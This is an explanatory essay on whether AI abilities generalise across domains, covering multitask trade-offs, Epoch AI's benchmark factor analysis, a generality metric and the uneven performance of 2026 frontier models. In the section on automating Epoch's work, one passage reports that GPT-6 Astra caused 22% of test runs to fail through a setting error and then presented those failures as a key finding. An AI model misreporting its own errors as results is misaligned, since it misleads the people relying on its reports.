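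A small network can be able to do two tasks separately but not together. Suppose its input is a coloured shape and it can respond by voice or by pressing a key, so there are four tasks: say the colour, say the shape, press a key for the colour, and press a key for the shape. One group of units represents colour, another represents shape, and both groups connect to both kinds of response. To say the colour of a red square, the network switches on the colour group and the voice response. To say the colour and press the key for the shape at the same time, it has to switch on both groups and both responses. Each response then receives "red" and "square" equally strongly, and nothing in the network indicates which signal belongs to which response.

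Giving each of the four tasks its own group keeps the signals from mixing, so the network can send colour to the voice and shape to the hand at the same time. But it then has to learn to recognise colour twice and shape twice. If each group needs 100 examples, this separate network needs 400, while a shared network, with one group per feature, needs 200. With ten features and ten kinds of response, the separate network needs 10,000 examples and the shared one 1,000, but the separate network can respond to ten features at once and the shared one to only one.

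| Network with ten features and ten responses | Groups to learn | Features it can respond to at once |
|---|---|---|
| Shared groups | 10 | 1 |
| A separate group for each task | 100 | 10 |

*Efficiency of learning vs. processing* (2020) reports that even modest overlap between tasks can drastically limit how many a network can perform at once. The best design therefore depends on whether learning tasks quickly or performing them in parallel matters more. *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (2020) notes that the earlier studies used shallow networks and simple tasks, so the size of the limit in a large language model is uncertain.

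Because of this trade-off, sharing that makes a new domain easier to learn can also make it harder to use alongside the others. In software, a developer can often avoid this easily by running two copies of a trained network, one for each task, without retraining either. Two copies need more computing power than one, and they have to exchange messages if one task depends on the other.

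## Is a system that is strong in one domain strong in the others?

A language model that does well on one test usually does well on most others. If developers had to improve a model in each domain separately, its score in chess would do little to predict its score in French. Strong scores across tests don't by themselves mean that breadth is easy to get, because developers have been working on nearly all domains at once.

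### One factor behind many scores

Psychologists noticed the same pattern in people more than a century ago. Charles Spearman found that people who did well on one mental test usually did well on the rest, and proposed a general factor, g, to account for it. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that general intelligence in this sense describes correlations between abilities, not how many abilities someone has. If a group of programs played only chess and draughts, and the ones that were better at chess were also better at draughts, the group would show a strong general factor even though every program in it was very narrow.

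To run this test on AI, researchers treat each model as a person and each benchmark as a mental test. Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most from model to model, and calculates how much of the total variation this one number accounts for. If the scores are on a common scale and every pair of n benchmarks has the same correlation r (zero or more), the share is

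r + (1 − r)/n.

| Correlation between benchmarks | 2 benchmarks | 10 benchmarks | 39 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 55% | 51% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 82% | 81% |

A share of one half therefore means nothing with two benchmarks and a great deal with 39.

The research group Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its 2025 analysis *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis (PCA) to the underlying scores. The first component accounted for about half the variation, and tests of graduate-level science, programming, competition mathematics and much else had positive and fairly similar weights on it. Epoch AI also ran PCA on random data of the same shape to see how large a component can get by chance. Only the first component of the benchmark data was clearly larger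 than that. The second was borderline, and the others looked like noise.

Epoch AI also compared benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. The relationship is therefore only slightly weaker across domains. Krakauer's preliminary results, which cover 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, also show strong positive correlations.

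Not every study has found a single factor. The *ADELE technical blog* compares two studies from 2023. Burnell and colleagues found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić found only one. According to the blog, this conflict suggests that such studies have not met basic conditions, including a wide enough range of tests.

The data also have gaps because nobody runs every model on every benchmark. Some of Epoch AI's pairwise correlations may be based on as few as five models. For the PCA, Epoch AI filled in missing scores using the five most similar models, which probably makes the scores look more consistent than they are.

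### Why models may improve everywhere at once

A strong general factor can appear even if improving one ability does nothing to improve the others. Suppose developers work on both chess and French and raise models' scores in each by 10 points a year. Individual models vary around this trend with a standard deviation of 5 points, independently for the two skills. The correlation between chess and French is then 0.89 across models released evenly over five successive years, but zero among models released in the same year.

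The main objection to reading the general factor as a single underlying ability is that models have improved over the years partly because their developers added computing power and data for every domain. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own correlations, noting that models released years apart differ on almost any task.

Epoch AI describes two possibilities, a "deep" world and a "contingent" one, in which benchmark scores would look about the same. In the deep world, one ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves them all. In the contingent world, there are many separate abilities, and developers work on each one because customers want models that can do many things.

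The second component is a small piece of evidence for the contingent world. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks but worse at video and the hardest mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The five lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI's explanation is that Anthropic had concentrated on coding and long tasks, which had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

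This pattern does not establish interference, in which training on code makes Claude worse at mathematics, because a developer that simply put less effort into mathematics would produce the same pattern. The weakness also did not last. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Anthropic's models had stayed strong in coding. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, an analysis from shortly before the proof, Claude Fable 5.1 still had the higher software score.

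Correlations between scores in different domains can't settle whether each domain takes more work to add than the last. Even if it did, scores would rise together as long as every developer did the extra work. The correlations do count against a severe trade-off, in which a gain in one domain usually means a loss in another.

### Buying breadth one domain at a time

What developers do is better evidence about the two worlds. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, describes the work as piecemeal. The first language models gained their breadth with almost no extra effort, because the public web covers so many topics. Once developers had used nearly all of it, progress became harder. A laboratory that wants its model to handle a particular programming language or area of finance may now have to find or generate a lot of data on that subject,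 then clean it, remove duplicates and paraphrase it. Teaching a model to use a web browser can take even more work, because developers have to build many simulated environments for it to practise in.

On this account, a model with a hundred abilities is partly the result of a hundred projects. That fits the contingent world, but there could still be a good deal of transfer between the projects. Ng thinks models generalise to some extent, but much less than people, who learn from far less reading and practice.

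Ng's account also suggests why later domains might take more work to add, even without any interference. Developers start with domains where data are plentiful, which leaves those that few people have written about or where answers are hard to check. The increase in work would then reflect the order in which developers added the domains, and any of the later ones would have been just as hard to add first. Ng doesn't give figures, so it isn't clear how fast the work increases, or whether it increases at all among the later domains.

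Epoch AI doubts that training on everything has any limit in principle, but if strength in each domain depends on training for it, someone has to pay for each improvement. Models would then keep getting broader only while investment kept growing.

A cleaner test would use a task so unusual that no developer had prepared for it. Epoch AI suggested this in 2025, but noted that outsiders can't tell what is unusual to a model without knowing its training data. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out, comes close. At its launch, every leading model scored below 1%, according to R&D World, although people could solve every game. The models' general ability evidently had not carried over to the games. GPT-6 Astra later reached 99.9%, using software that preserves its hidden reasoning from one call to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports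 that it also needed no more actions than people do. This surprised the test's makers, who had expected models to remain less efficient than people.

The test was public by then, so OpenAI could have trained for games of this kind. The low scores at launch are therefore better evidence about transfer than the later high scores.

### Separating generality from capability

The general factor describes a group of models, so it can't show how general any one of them is. In 2021, researchers who compare humans, other animals and machines published a metric of generality that works for a single system. It requires only a measure of how difficult each task is, not a list of domains or other systems for comparison.

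Let ψ(h) be the share of tasks of difficulty h that a system solves. Its capability is the area under this curve,

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh.

To measure how far the successes are spread out, the metric also uses

M = ∫ h ψ(h) dh,

which is larger when more of the successes are on hard tasks. The spread is S = √(2M − Ψ²), and generality is 1/S. A system that solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it has a spread of zero, so its generality is infinite, however low that difficulty is.

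These three imaginary systems have the same capability.

| What the system solves | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task up to difficulty 5 | 5 | 0 | Infinite |
| Every task up to 2, and half of those from 2 to 8 | 5 | 3 | 0.33 |
| Half of the tasks at every difficulty up to 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.20 |

The last row could describe a specialist. If half the tasks at each difficulty are chess and half are French, a program that solves every chess task and no French task solves half the tasks at each difficulty. The metric reflects this gap even though it doesn't use domain labels. If the program also learned to solve every French task, its capability would double to 10 and its spread would fall to zero.

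Applying the metric to people, animals and AI systems showed that some very specialised individuals had high capability. But groups with high capability rarely showed diminishing returns in generality. This is mild evidence against the idea that generality becomes harder to maintain as a system improves, although the AI systems were much simpler than today's.

The answer depends heavily on how one measures difficulty. Models that proved theorems in 2026 may still have trouble following a tangled line across a picture, which a small child can do. If difficulty is based on how often humans succeed, such a model fails easy tasks while solving hard ones, and its generality is low. If it is based on how often other AI models succeed, the picture task counts as hard and the same model looks much more general.

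### How uneven the best models are

People who work with language models call this unevenness jaggedness. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes Claude Fable 5.2 as almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. The remaining gaps are harder to describe because they are no longer mainly simple errors or invented facts.

Some gaps between domains are small. Lee calculated separate versions of the ECI for mathematics and software engineering. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software, while Fable 5.1 scored 167 in software. The scale is defined so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5, released about a year later, scores 150. Astra's two scores therefore differ by 6 points, less than a third of the 20-point difference between those two models.

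Larger gaps appear on realistic work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do and graded the results by the standard they would apply to an employee. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work that needed judgement. In a pilot experiment, Astra set a limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

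Hong (2026) tested newer versions in the next round, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* The two leading models roughly tied on the ECI, but GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65% on Epoch AI's tasks, while Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher. Neither met the employee standard. The October round had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and with so few, two or three tasks can create a gap between averages. Still, the ECI had ranked GPT-6 Astra above Fable 5.1 in October, when the two tied at this work, so the index seems a poor guide to small differences between the best models.

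The ranking of models can also reverse on a different set of tasks. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks in 11 domains, including chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but was weak at software engineering. In the domain called alignment, it scored 37.6% against 9.3% for Fable 5.2. Much of that lead came from healthcare and insurance tasks in which Astra asked for permission before acting and did not leak personal data. Mowshowitz (2026), who quotes the alignment result in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, is sceptical of the measure and describes Astra as a model that solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted.

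All of this is consistent with the general factor. In the chess and French example, the two skills correlate at 0.89 across five years of models but not at all within one year. Comparing two models released in the same month removes most of the variation that the general factor captures, and the remaining differences largely reflect their developers' priorities, plus noise.

Judging research is one of the stranger weak spots of AI models. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had strong opinions. They estimate that a human expert would agree with the labels 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. In November, the month in which Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, Sarah Wang repeated the test with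 newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026).

A score slightly under 50% means only that the model can't do the task, since someone who guessed on all 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%. The test may also understate the models' ability. A reader of the forum version of *TASTE* objected that the human judges spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, while the models used very little reasoning and had no web search. GPT-6.2 Astra leads on TasteVal, another test of research taste, though Mowshowitz notes that TasteVal may measure experimental design instead and that some answers may have leaked. A computer can check every step of a proof, which gives developers an unlimited supply of reliable rewards for training a model to prove theorems, but there is no such check for judging proposals, because the quality of a research idea may take years to become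 clear.

### A profile with ten parts

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues tried to measure an AI system's abilities across ten domains. Each domain is worth 10 points, and an educated adult would score about 100.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
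| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

From GPT-4 to GPT-5, seven domains improved, three stayed the same and none got worse. GPT-5 is a different model with more resources behind it, so this comparison doesn't measure interference. But the figures show no clear sign that gaining hearing and vision damaged reading or mathematics.

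Adding up the ten scores lets GPT-5's strength in mathematics make up for its zero in storing new memories, but in many jobs skill in mathematics can't make up for that inability. Multiplying the scores instead, as Armstrong did with three abilities in his model of specialists, would give GPT-5 an overall score of zero.

Some of these gaps have since narrowed, most clearly the one in reasoning on new problems, which ARC-AGI-3 tests. The gap in memory has narrowed more slowly. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported little evidence that models learned from experience when they played a complex board game repeatedly. This weakness affects every domain, because a model that can't learn on the job depends on its developers to prepare it for each job in advance, which is the laborious process Ng describes.

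A project that requires several skills can fail because of a weakness in one. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and counts a project as completed only if the result is at least as good as a paid professional's. The best agent completed 2.5% of projects when the test came out. Fable 5 later completed 15.8%, about twice as many as Opus 4.8, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The rate is rising quickly, but it is far below what the same models' scores on separate skills might suggest.

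### Where general models have replaced specialists

Mathematics is one domain where a general model has overtaken specialised systems. In 2024, two specialised Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems. A year later, a version of the company's general Gemini model solved five of that year's six, working in ordinary language. More recently, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, for a model that also browses the web and fills in forms.

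Something similar had already happened in language processing. In both fields, much of the relevant knowledge exists as text, and skills such as following an argument are useful far outside the field.

The US National Hurricane Center now uses a model that Google DeepMind built to forecast hurricanes. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026), Michael Lowry reports that up to early September, its five-day predictions of storms' paths beat the center's official forecasts by as much as 30%. This doesn't show how a general model of the same size would do after training on the same weather records. Reading about hurricanes presumably helps little with predicting them, since the useful information is in measurements of wind, temperature and pressure. A language model doesn't need to learn to predict hurricanes itself if it can call the forecasting model as a tool.

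Specialized models are also still used where a general model would be good enough but too slow or expensive. Epoch AI's 2025 analysis gives the example of Cursor's Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit while they type. A large general model might well make better suggestions, but they would arrive after the programmer had finished typing.
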